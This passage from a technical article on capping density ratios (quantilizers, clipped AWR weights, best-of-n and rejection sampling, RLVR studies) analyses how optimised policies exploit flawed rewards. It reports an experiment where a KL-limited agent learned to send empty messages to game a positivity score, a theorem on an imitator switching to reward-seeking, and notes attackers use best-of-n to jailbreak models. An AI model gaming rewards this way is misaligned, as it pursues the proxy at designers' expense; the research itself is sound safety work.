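AWR's actions are weighted averages of the recorded actions, so they stay within the convex hull of those actions. DDPG+BC can move beyond the hull if the value function increases in that direction. The hull also includes actions outside the support, such as driving straight ahead in the obstacle example, which is an average of going left and right. With a Gaussian policy, only the mean stays inside the hull, so individual samples can fall outside it.

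At low temperatures, AWR also learns mostly from a few recordings, because a single weight of e^10 can outweigh many of e^2. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this, is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the running example's 1,000 recordings, it is about 147 at β = 0.1, 8 at β = 0.05 and 1 at β = 0.02. At β = 0.02, the network learns almost entirely from the single recording of the shortcut. Park and colleagues observed severe overfitting when they trained AWR at a low temperature on the smallest dataset for a maze task.

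The remaining reason is that all of AWR's weights are positive, so training can raise the probability of every recorded action, good or bad. In the extreme case, AWR reverts to plain cloning, the problem Kozakowski and colleagues identified. This is a drawback for designers who want more reward, but plain cloning has the lowest possible cost multiplier.

These comparisons measure only the recorded reward. An algorithm that moves beyond the recorded actions has no cost bound, so the features that improve DDPG+BC's scores also remove its protection against hidden costs. SfBC is a better compromise. It works like BCQ without the adjustment, so if the cloned policy matches D, choosing the best of N samples keeps the cost multiplier to at most N. SfBC also scored higher than AWR in nine of the 16 combinations and tied in one.

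Park and colleagues also measured how far policies were from an expert's choices on six tasks. In many of them, further training with new experience brought the policy closer to the expert in the states it visited itself, but barely changed its accuracy on recorded states. Offline algorithms may therefore already do nearly as well as they can in familiar states, and their main weakness may be unfamiliar ones. The recordings provide no estimate of D in unfamiliar states, so a cap computed from them has no clear meaning there, and the policy's actions depend on how the network generalizes.

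### When the data overstate a rare action

With finite data, a policy can exceed a cap relative to D even if the network fits the data perfectly. Let D̂(a) be the share of recordings that show action a. Suppose demonstrators take some action once in a million attempts, and it appears once in a dataset of 1,000 recordings. D̂(a) is then 0.001, a thousand times the true probability. A policy that satisfies a cap of 10 relative to D̂ may take the action 1% of the time, which makes its ratio to D 10,000. If the action causes one million units of harm, the expected harm from it is 1 unit per attempt for the demonstrators and 10,000 for the policy.

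The cap still holds on average over all the datasets the demonstrators might have produced. Let S be the dataset and π_S the policy trained on it. For every possible dataset, the cap requires

π_S(a) ≤ M·D̂_S(a).

Now average both sides over datasets. Each recording shows action a with probability D(a), so the average of D̂_S(a) is D(a), and

E[π_S(a)] ≤ M·D(a).

Multiplying by c(a) and summing over actions shows that the average hidden cost is at most M·k, as before. The rare action appears in about one dataset in 1,000, and 10,000/1,000 = 10. The proof requires designers to fix M before they see the data, but it doesn't require independent recordings or accurate rewards.

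Suppose the designers in the running example clone the best-scoring 100 of 1,000 recordings. The result depends on how many recordings happen to show the shortcut.

| Recordings of the shortcut | Share of datasets | Policy's shortcut probability | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 1% | 10 |
| 2 | 18% | 2% | 20 |
| 3 | 6% | 3% | 30 |
| 4 or more | 2% | at least 4% | at least 40 |

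The average cost is 10, which is the quantilizer's bound, but about a quarter of datasets produce a policy that exceeds it. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of datasets can lead to a cost above 100 times the bound. A bound on the average over datasets is useful to a company that trains many policies on separate data. It offers less protection to a company that trains one policy and installs it on every robot, because a bad dataset then affects all of them.

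Collecting more data helps, but slowly. Estimating the shortcut's probability to within about 10% requires around 100,000 recordings. The same relative precision requires around 100 million for an action that demonstrators take once in a million attempts.

### One lucky score

Rare actions also have less reliable scores. A common action's lucky and unlucky scores largely cancel out over hundreds of recordings, but an action that appears once has only one score. Exponential weights make this problem worse.

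Suppose 900 recordings show the ordinary method and the other 100 each show a different rare action. All the actions are equally good, but each score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest-scoring rare action typically scores about 0.5 above its true average. At β = 0.1, this multiplies its weight by e^5, or about 150, while the average multiplier across all recordings is about 7.4. That action therefore gets around 2% of the total weight, 20 times its share of the data. If its true probability is one in a million, its density ratio is about 20,000.

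With 100 rare actions, at least one will nearly always be lucky. A filter that keeps the top tenth of recordings also tends to keep lucky actions, but no single recording can get more than 1% of the weight. The result about averages holds regardless of how the scores are produced, so it still applies to the filter.

### The effective support of a language model

For a language model, strict support excludes no finite text, because the model gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability at each step. Even the extremely improbable sequence that Kwa and colleagues found is within Llama's support. Developers often sample with a cutoff that drops the least likely tokens at each step, but the cutoff uses the trained model's own probabilities, so it doesn't remove a text that training has made likely.

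Researchers instead study effective support, what a model can produce in a realistic number of attempts. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt (pass@1), but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts (pass@128). Adding a weak KL penalty to the training barely changed pass@1 but greatly reduced pass@128, so the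 penalty did not preserve the base model's range.

Wrong reasoning can produce a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On the school-level benchmark GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found the probabilities similar to those of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. They conclude that RLVR does not introduce new reasoning, but the probability test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model per problem.

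In contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. This training is cloning with the stronger model as the demonstrator, so that model's outputs define D.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, define a question as accessible to a model if the model's chance of answering correctly exceeds an explicit threshold, ε. Since they can't observe this chance directly, they count a question as solved if at least one of a fixed number of attempts is correct. They used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts for most mathematics comparisons and between 1,024 and 16,384 for other tasks. Zero successes in 8,192 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success is below about 1 in 2,700.

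| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

All of these models lost more questions than they gained. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and a model given many attempts can also get a question right by guessing. Answers in AIME, a mathematics contest used as one of the benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly get any AIME question right at least once in 8,192 attempts. The base model often wrote correct answers in a form that the checker rejected, so Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and extended the answer processing.

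A trained model can stay within the base model's effective support and still have very large density ratios. On one of Wu and colleagues' graph-coloring tasks, the base model needed between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts per problem to solve half of the problems at least once, while an RLVR-trained model solved 88% on the first attempt. For a typical problem, training therefore made correct answers at least several hundred times as likely. This is good when the check is reliable, but if the check accepts a harmful answer that the base model writes once in 1,000 attempts, training can amplify that answer in the same way.

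### Training compared with the ideal formula

Exponential weighting has a simple form when the reward is either 1 or 0. If the base model's answers pass the check with probability c, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by

exp(1/β)/(1 − c + c·exp(1/β)).

As β approaches zero, this factor approaches 1/c, and the policy becomes the base model restricted to accepted answers, which is the quantilizer with q = c. With a binary reward, the ideal solution therefore has a cost multiplier of at most 1/c at any temperature. This bound is about 8 on a problem that the base model solves 12% of the time, but a million if only one answer in a million passes. The guarantee is weakest on the hardest problems, where tricking the check may also be easier than solving the problem.

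Wu and colleagues prove that this ideal policy can't have a lower pass@k than the base model for any k. The losses in the table, especially ProRL's 175 lost questions against 48 gained, therefore suggest that real training departs from the ideal formula. This is probably because training reinforces the correct answers that the model happens to sample, making them more likely to be sampled again.

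This matters for the cost bound. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are correct, spread evenly over 1,000 different solutions. The ideal policy raises each solution's probability a hundredfold. A policy that produces only one of them has a density ratio of 100,000, although both policies' answers always pass the check. If that solution has a flaw the check misses, the cost can be a thousand times higher than under the ideal policy.

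Randomness at the level of tokens can hide this narrowing. Wu and colleagues found that one RLVR-trained model's token choices were less predictable than its base model's, even though the entropy (a measure of variety) of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

### Replies and later findings

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. RLVR typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of answers. In their experiment, training from epoch 5 to 20 raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2%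 to 70.6%.

This calculation treats the estimate of 1/8 as the true success rate. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of producing at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Some of the problems that Chen and colleagues treat as solved therefore still leave room for improvement.

Their other evidence is more direct. Some problems the base model never solved in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR, though a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no observed successes, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With no correct answers to reinforce, this training can only lower the probability of wrong ones. Reward-weighted imitation never does this because all its weights are positive. Lowering probabilities can help a model find new solutions,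 but it doesn't control where the removed probability goes, and some could go to answers the base model almost never gives.

Other work remains divided on whether RLVR creates new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR combines simple skills into chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that appeared only later in training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), however, concludes that training changes the distribution of outputs but leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that RL mostly selects among existing solutions when the base model already succeeds, but may produce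 new behavior near the limit of the model's abilities.

For hidden costs, the dispute matters less than it might seem, since an answer doesn't have to be new to be harmful.

### Errors in the base model

A limit on divergence from a base model protects designers only if the base model resembles the people it imitates. Let B(a) be the probability that the base model gives to an action. The policy's true density ratio is then a product:

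π(a)/D(a) = (π(a)/B(a)) × (B(a)/D(a)).

A cap of M against the base model limits only the first factor, the ratio of the policy's probability to B(a). If B(a) is also never more than K times D(a), the cost multiplier is at most M·K. But maximum likelihood training doesn't limit K, because it minimizes forward KL, which can be small even when B(a) is many times D(a) for some rare actions.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to a base model that closely approximates the demonstrators, yet have an infinite KL divergence from the demonstrators themselves. Suppose the demonstrators never take some action and the base model takes it once in 2,000 attempts. The forward KL divergence between them is only 0.0005 nats. A policy that copies the base model exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the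 demonstrators. A density-ratio cap has the same problem, since a cap of 10 against the base model would let the policy take the action up to 0.5% of the time.

Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every program that could predict the demonstrators' actions. It weights each program by how short it is and how well it has predicted so far, then averages the programs' predictions. The argument has four steps.

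1. Take any of these programs and add an instruction to pursue nearly maximal reward once a certain event has happened. The event is something that has never occurred before.
2. If the instruction adds Δ bits to the program, the new program has about 2^−Δ times the original's weight, because each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other.
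4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the switch to reward-seeking a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. A reinforcement learning agent can make the switch with certainty at a total KL cost of about Δ bits, however long it continues afterwards.

Δ depends mainly on the length of the description needed for the reward and the event, not on how safely the demonstrators behaved. More data rule out some simple events because they have now happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

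A cap on the density ratio of whole trajectories would limit this switch better than a KL budget. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of one in a million, a KL budget of 13.8 nats allows it every time, while a cap of 10 allows it once in 100,000 attempts. But the cap is relative to the imitator, so the cost bound still doesn't hold if the demonstrators would never behave this way.

The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer can run. It also implies danger only if policies with nearly maximal reward are harmful and the agent is capable enough to find them. Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's side, and the agent's reward was a separate model's score for how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral was also the base model, and the agent was limited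 to a KL divergence from it of 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

The agents learned to send empty messages, because an empty message from the teacher often led to an empty reply from the student, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. They used most of their divergence budget on the first few messages. After that, empty messages continued an established pattern and added little divergence. The 20-nat agent also changed its line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. A low average divergence per token is therefore a poor sign of safety. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

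A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, but they did not measure this in the training data. If they are right, the agent was further from the human writers than from the model that imitates them. The experiment also tests only whether an agent can exploit a simple behavior that the imitator fails to rule out, and the only harm was an unhelpful teacher.

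Their proposed remedy uses an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. The table applies this to the running example, with three plausible models.

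| Method | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8% | 90% | 91.95% | 87.8% |
| Careful | 12% | 9.9% | 8% | 8% |
| Shortcut | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 4.15% |

If the true distribution D is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. K is then at most 1, so capping the policy's density ratio against the imitator at M restores the original cost bound for the actions the policy takes itself. In the table, a cap of 10 would limit the shortcut to 0.5%. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL budgets. Designers can make the probability of ever excluding D as small as they like by keeping more models in the plausible set, but the imitator then asks for help more often. These requests become rarer with experience, since the cube of their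 probability has a finite sum over all time.

Like the idealized Bayesian imitator, this one requires too much computation to run. An ensemble of trained networks could replace the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where failures could be catastrophic. The guarantee would fail if every network in the ensemble made the same mistake about a rare action.

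## Capping the density ratio in practice, and what it costs

Even designers who trust their base distribution need a procedure that keeps the policy under the cap. Most such procedures draw actions from D and accept only some of them, and the share they accept determines the cap. If a procedure accepts action a with probability g(a), and accepts a share G of all draws, then

π(a) = D(a)·g(a)/G ≤ D(a)/G,

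because g(a) is at most 1. A procedure that accepts a tenth of its draws therefore makes no action more than ten times as common. This holds however wrong or noisy the scores are.

### Clipped weights

Exponential weights can become so large that gradients explode, so Peng and colleagues replace every weight above 20 with 20. They use β = 0.05, which means any action with an advantage above 0.05·ln 20 ≈ 0.15 gets the maximum weight. Clipping the weights also lowers the density ratio.

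Weighting a recording by w has the same effect on the ideal policy as accepting it with probability w/20. The accepted share is then the average clipped weight divided by 20, so the cap on the density ratio is 20 divided by the average clipped weight. In the running example at β = 0.05, the clipped weight is 0.55 for the ordinary method and 20 for the other two. The average is 2.49, so the cap is 8.0. Clipping reduces the shortcut's probability from 35% to 0.8%, and the average proxy reward from 0.87 to 0.74.

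The cap on the density ratio depends on the estimated average return V as well as the clip value. An error in V cancels out within a state if the weights aren't clipped. With clipping, an overestimate shrinks the weights that are below the clip but can leave the largest ones at 20, which makes them larger relative to the rest.

| Error in V | Average clipped weight | Largest density ratio | Shortcut's probability |
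|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 20 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 2.49 | 8.0 | 0.8% |
| +0.2 | 0.43 | 47 | 4.7% |
| +0.3 | 0.075 | 265 | 26.5% |

No weight exceeds 20 in any row, but the largest ratio varies from 1 to 265. An underestimate of 0.2 pushes every weight up to the clip, which turns training into plain cloning. The average weight can also differ between tasks, so a dataset with an average of 2.5 overall may contain a task where the average is 0.05 and the ratio can reach 400.

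Designers who want a fixed cap M can choose the clip from the data instead. The clip divided by the average clipped weight never falls as the clip rises, so a simple search can find the clip at which this ratio equals M. In the running example, with M = 10 and β = 0.05, that clip is about 226, and the policy takes the shortcut 1% of the time and earns 0.80. The cap is almost the same as with a clip of 20 because the higher clip lets the careful method's weight rise to 220, which raises the average. The resulting policy is the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem with the added condition that no density ratio exceeds M. As β approaches zero, this policy becomes the quantilizer.

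A lower limit on the weights also gives a fixed cap on the density ratio. Larchenko clips advantages to between −2 and 2, so every weight lies between e^−2 (0.14) and e^2 (7.4). Because the average weight can't fall below 0.14, the ratio can't exceed e^4, or about 55, even if the value estimates are badly wrong. This cap applies to a single training round, and the folding system goes through many. The system also gives the network the advantage as an input, amplifies the effect of that input when the robot acts, and can choose the best of several candidate actions. Any of these can raise the ratio further.

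### Keeping the top fraction

Cloning only the best-scoring fraction q of the recordings caps the density ratio relative to the recordings at 1/q. This requires no estimate of an average weight, because the accepted share is fixed at q.

With a fixed score as the cutoff, the cap depends on the share of recordings that pass. If 3% pass, the cap is about 33. Designers have to remeasure this share whenever the scores or the data change. In tasks that involve chance, a policy cloned from the kept recordings can still exceed the cap over several steps.

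The same method works at deployment if a model can generate many candidates. The model draws N candidates and picks one at random from the best qN. Each candidate's chance of being picked is at most 1/(qN), whatever the other candidates are, so the probability of choosing action a is at most N·D(a)/(qN) = D(a)/q, the quantilizer's cap. In the running example, picking from the best 10 of 100 candidates gives an average proxy reward of 0.77 and takes the shortcut 1% of the time. Picking from the best 1,000 of 10,000 gives 0.80, almost exactly the ideal quantilizer's reward.

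### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n candidates, as BCQ does with its ten candidates when it leaves them unadjusted. The cap of 10 derived for BCQ therefore becomes n. Action a can be returned only if it appears in at least one of the n draws, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most n·D(a), where D(a) is its probability in a single draw.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities when no two actions have the same score. If F(a) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower, then

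π(a) = F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n.

Factoring the right-hand side shows that the density ratio is at most n·F(a)^(n−1). For n = 10, an action in the middle of the ranking has a ratio of at most 0.02. Only rare actions near the top of the ranking have ratios close to n.

| n | Shortcut's probability | Average proxy reward | Actual KL | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.40 |
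| 100 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 2.44 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.93 | 4.56 | 5.91 |

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula in the last column is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, although several earlier papers used it as the exact value. If the base model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula's value grows without limit.

The values in both columns grow slowly with n, which makes a large n look safer than it is. Raising n from 10 to 1,000 adds 4.5 nats to the formula but multiplies the worst-case hidden cost by 100. Quality may improve much less. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n can beat the base model in at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons, which is 91% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 100.

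The bound depends on the total number of draws, including those the designers don't control. If a user requests five answers from a best-of-10 system and keeps the one that scores highest, the cap is 50. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers use best-of-n to jailbreak language models. Developers also train models on best-of-n outputs, as Meta did for Llama 2. If they train a model to imitate best-of-10 sampling and then apply best-of-10 to it, the cap relative to the original model is 100.

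Blockwise best-of-n chooses among candidates for each segment of a response. It reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with n about ten times smaller. However, the caps multiply across segments, so four candidates for each of ten segments permit a ratio of 4^10, about a million, for the whole response.

### Rejection sampling with an imperfect reward

A larger N also makes best-of-N more likely to choose responses that the reward model overrates. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze this for a reward model whose average squared error on the base model's responses is ε². The cost bound applies to squared error because it is never negative. Best-of-N can therefore multiply the average squared error by at most N, so the average error on the chosen responses is at most √N·ε.

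The paper's bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy adds this error to a term roughly proportional to C/N, where C is the comparison policy's average density ratio. Drawing more responses makes the sampler less likely to miss good ones but more likely to pick overrated ones. Even at the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible guarantee is of order √C·ε. For ε = 0.01 and small C, these are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

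Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, comes close to the best possible guarantee by using rejection sampling:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score each one with the reward model, giving scores r.
2. Find the number λ for which w = max(0, (r − λ)/β) averages 1 over these responses. This w is the density ratio the algorithm aims for.
3. Set M = (R_max − λ)/β, the largest value w can take, where R_max is the largest possible reward.
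4. Draw new responses one at a time, accept each with probability w/M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If the algorithm rejects N responses in a row, return one more draw without filtering it.

The target in step 2 is the exact solution to reward maximization with a chi-squared penalty, the kind χPO adds during training. Since w averages about 1, step 4 accepts about one draw in M, and the density ratio is at most about M. The unfiltered draw in step 5 only moves the policy closer to the base model. In the running example at β = 0.05, λ is 0.48 and M is 10.4.

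With enough draws, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√C·ε + β·C + ε²/β.

Setting β = ε/√C reduces this bound to order √C·ε, which no algorithm can improve by more than a constant factor. Unlike the bound for best-of-N, this one doesn't get worse as N grows, but choosing the best β requires knowing ε and C. The number of draws needed grows roughly as R_max/β, whereas sampling the exponential policy in the same way would take on the order of exp(R_max/β) draws. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 20 draws compared with about 485 million.

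If designers lower M to tighten the cap and accept every response with w above M, the acceptance rate falls below 1/M, so the true cap is higher than M. In the running example, if they target the exponential policy at β = 0.05 with M = 10, they accept only 6.6% of draws, and the shortcut's ratio is 15. They can report the cap as one divided by the measured acceptance rate, or they can allow ten draws in total, including the unfiltered one, which guarantees a ratio of at most 10 by the union bound.

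Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm with best-of-N on school mathematics (GSM8K), university-level questions and harder mathematics problems. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and tested four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model, with N = 8,192, for the smallest reward model (OASST) and the largest (ARMO).

| Base model | OASST, rejection sampling | OASST, best-of-N | ARMO, rejection sampling | ARMO, best-of-N |
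|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.87 | −5.61 | 12.44 | 13.12 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.25 | −3.06 | 4.79 | 5.87 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.20 | −4.35 | 29.66 | 30.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.15 | −12.10 | 53.19 | 63.69 |

With OASST, best-of-N made all four models worse than answering once without selection, but rejection sampling did not. With ARMO, best-of-N did better than rejection sampling for every model, although only Mistral's difference is clearly larger than the margin of error. Limiting the density ratio therefore helps when the reward is poor but can reduce accuracy when it is good.

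The comparison somewhat favors rejection sampling because Huang and colleagues report the best β for each case but fix N. They found that best-of-N performed similarly when N was well chosen. They suspect that the binary accuracy measure hides an advantage that might appear if graders also checked the reasoning.

In one set of experiments, the program switched to best-of-N if rejection sampling accepted no response. This fallback would break the cap in a safety application, since it allows a density ratio of up to 8,192 instead of returning to the base model. In the runs behind the table, rejection sampling always accepted a response in time.

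### The price on the running example

The first five rows of the table compare procedures with a cap of 10. The other two have no cap.

| Procedure | Shortcut's probability | Largest density ratio | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 10 | 0.80 |
| Exponential weights at β = 0.05, clip of 226 | 1% | 10 | 0.80 |
| Random choice from the best 10 of 100 | 1% | 10 | 0.77 |
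| Best of 10 | 1% | 10 | 0.70 |
| Chi-squared rejection sampling, β = 0.052 | 1% | 10 | 0.69 |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.1 | 4.9% | 49 | 0.72 |
| Always the best-scoring supported action | 100% | 1,000 | 1.00 |

With the same cap, best-of-10 and chi-squared rejection sampling still use the ordinary method more than a third of the time, while the quantilizer never uses it. Replacing uncapped exponential weighting at β = 0.1 with the quantilizer does not reduce proxy reward here.

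The quantilizer scores 0.20 lower than a policy that always chooses the best-scoring action, which would be a real loss only if the shortcut were harmless. Under a cap of M, an action with base probability p can have probability at most M·p, so a policy can always choose the best action only if M is at least 1/p. The cap therefore sacrifices little when good behavior is fairly common and a lot when the best behavior is both rare and harmless.

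This happens with language models on hard problems. In the graph-coloring experiment by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, training made correct answers several hundred times as likely. A cap of 10 would have kept success on a typical problem below 1%. Larchenko accepted a milder form of this limitation in the folding robot, noting that reweighting lets a policy discover very little new behavior. The robot could already fold successfully some of the time, and the competition required it to do so reliably.

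### Evidence for a looser cap

To justify loosening the cap, designers need evidence about harm that the proxy reward doesn't measure, which usually means having people inspect what the policy does. A higher proxy reward and more recordings with the same score are not enough, since a harmful shortcut could have both.

A moderate cap makes inspection easier. Demonstrators take the shortcut once in 1,000 attempts, so reviewers would need about 3,000 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing it. A policy with a cap of 10 takes it once in 100 attempts, so about 300 recordings are enough. Reviewers would find it sooner if they started with the actions that have the largest density ratios.

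Suppose reviewers examine 300 independent uses of some rare action and find no damage. With 95% confidence, the action causes damage in fewer than 1% of uses. If the loss from one instance of damage is at most 1,000, the expected loss is at most about 10 per use. This reasoning requires reviewers who know what damage to look for and a reliable upper limit on the loss.

Designers can then exempt that action and keep the cap on everything else. If C_A is the largest expected cost of any exempt action, the policy's expected cost is at most

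M·k + C_A,

which is 10 + 10 = 20 here, even if the policy takes the exempt action every time. Raising the general cap to 1,000 would also permit this, but the guarantee would then be only 1,000. The exemption applies to the action in the situations that reviewers examined, since the same action could be harmful elsewhere.

Evidence that the demonstrators' average cost is lower than assumed would also justify a looser cap. If k were 0.1 instead of 1, a cap of 100 would give the same guarantee that a cap of 10 gives when k is 1. But if the sample happened to contain no shortcut, the estimate of k would be too low.

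### What to log during training

The most useful number to log is the largest normalized weight, meaning the largest weight divided by the average. It estimates the maximum density ratio of the ideal policy, and therefore the worst-case cost multiplier. Designers should compute it after any clipping, and separately for each task or group of similar states. For rejection sampling, one divided by the acceptance rate serves the same purpose.

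Designers should also log the effective sample size. For N recordings, it equals N/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. CV² is also the chi-squared divergence of the weighted data from the unweighted data.

The same quantity determines how many candidates a sampler needs to imitate exponential weighting. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to its exponential weight. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the exponential policy's KL divergence from this sampler is at most log(1 + CV²/n). In the running example at β = 0.05, CV² is about 126, so the bound is 2.6 nats for n = 10 and 0.12 for n = 1,000. By the union bound, the sampler's density ratio is still at most n, so with n = 10 it cannot reproduce the exponential policy's ratio of 350 on the shortcut.

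An average divergence can be small even when the density ratio is very large on one action, because each action contributes in proportion to its probability under the policy. For example, one of a million recordings might have a very large weight while the others have equal weights.

| Largest normalized weight | That recording's share of the weight | KL | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
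| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0004 | 990,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9,900 |

At a weight of 100, neither the KL divergence nor the effective sample size reveals the problem. At 10,000, the effective sample size has collapsed, but the KL divergence is 0.08 nats, which would still look small on most training dashboards. Only the largest normalized weight reveals the problem in every row.

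These numbers describe the ideal policy, and the trained network may differ from it. Designers should therefore sample actions from the network, subtract each action's log-probability under the base model from its log-probability under the network, and record both the maximum and the average difference. For a language model, these should be the log-probabilities of the whole response.

The largest density ratio among the samples is only a lower bound on the true maximum. If the base model takes an action once in a billion attempts and the policy takes it once in a million, the ratio is 1,000, but 10,000 samples from the policy have a 1% chance of including that action.
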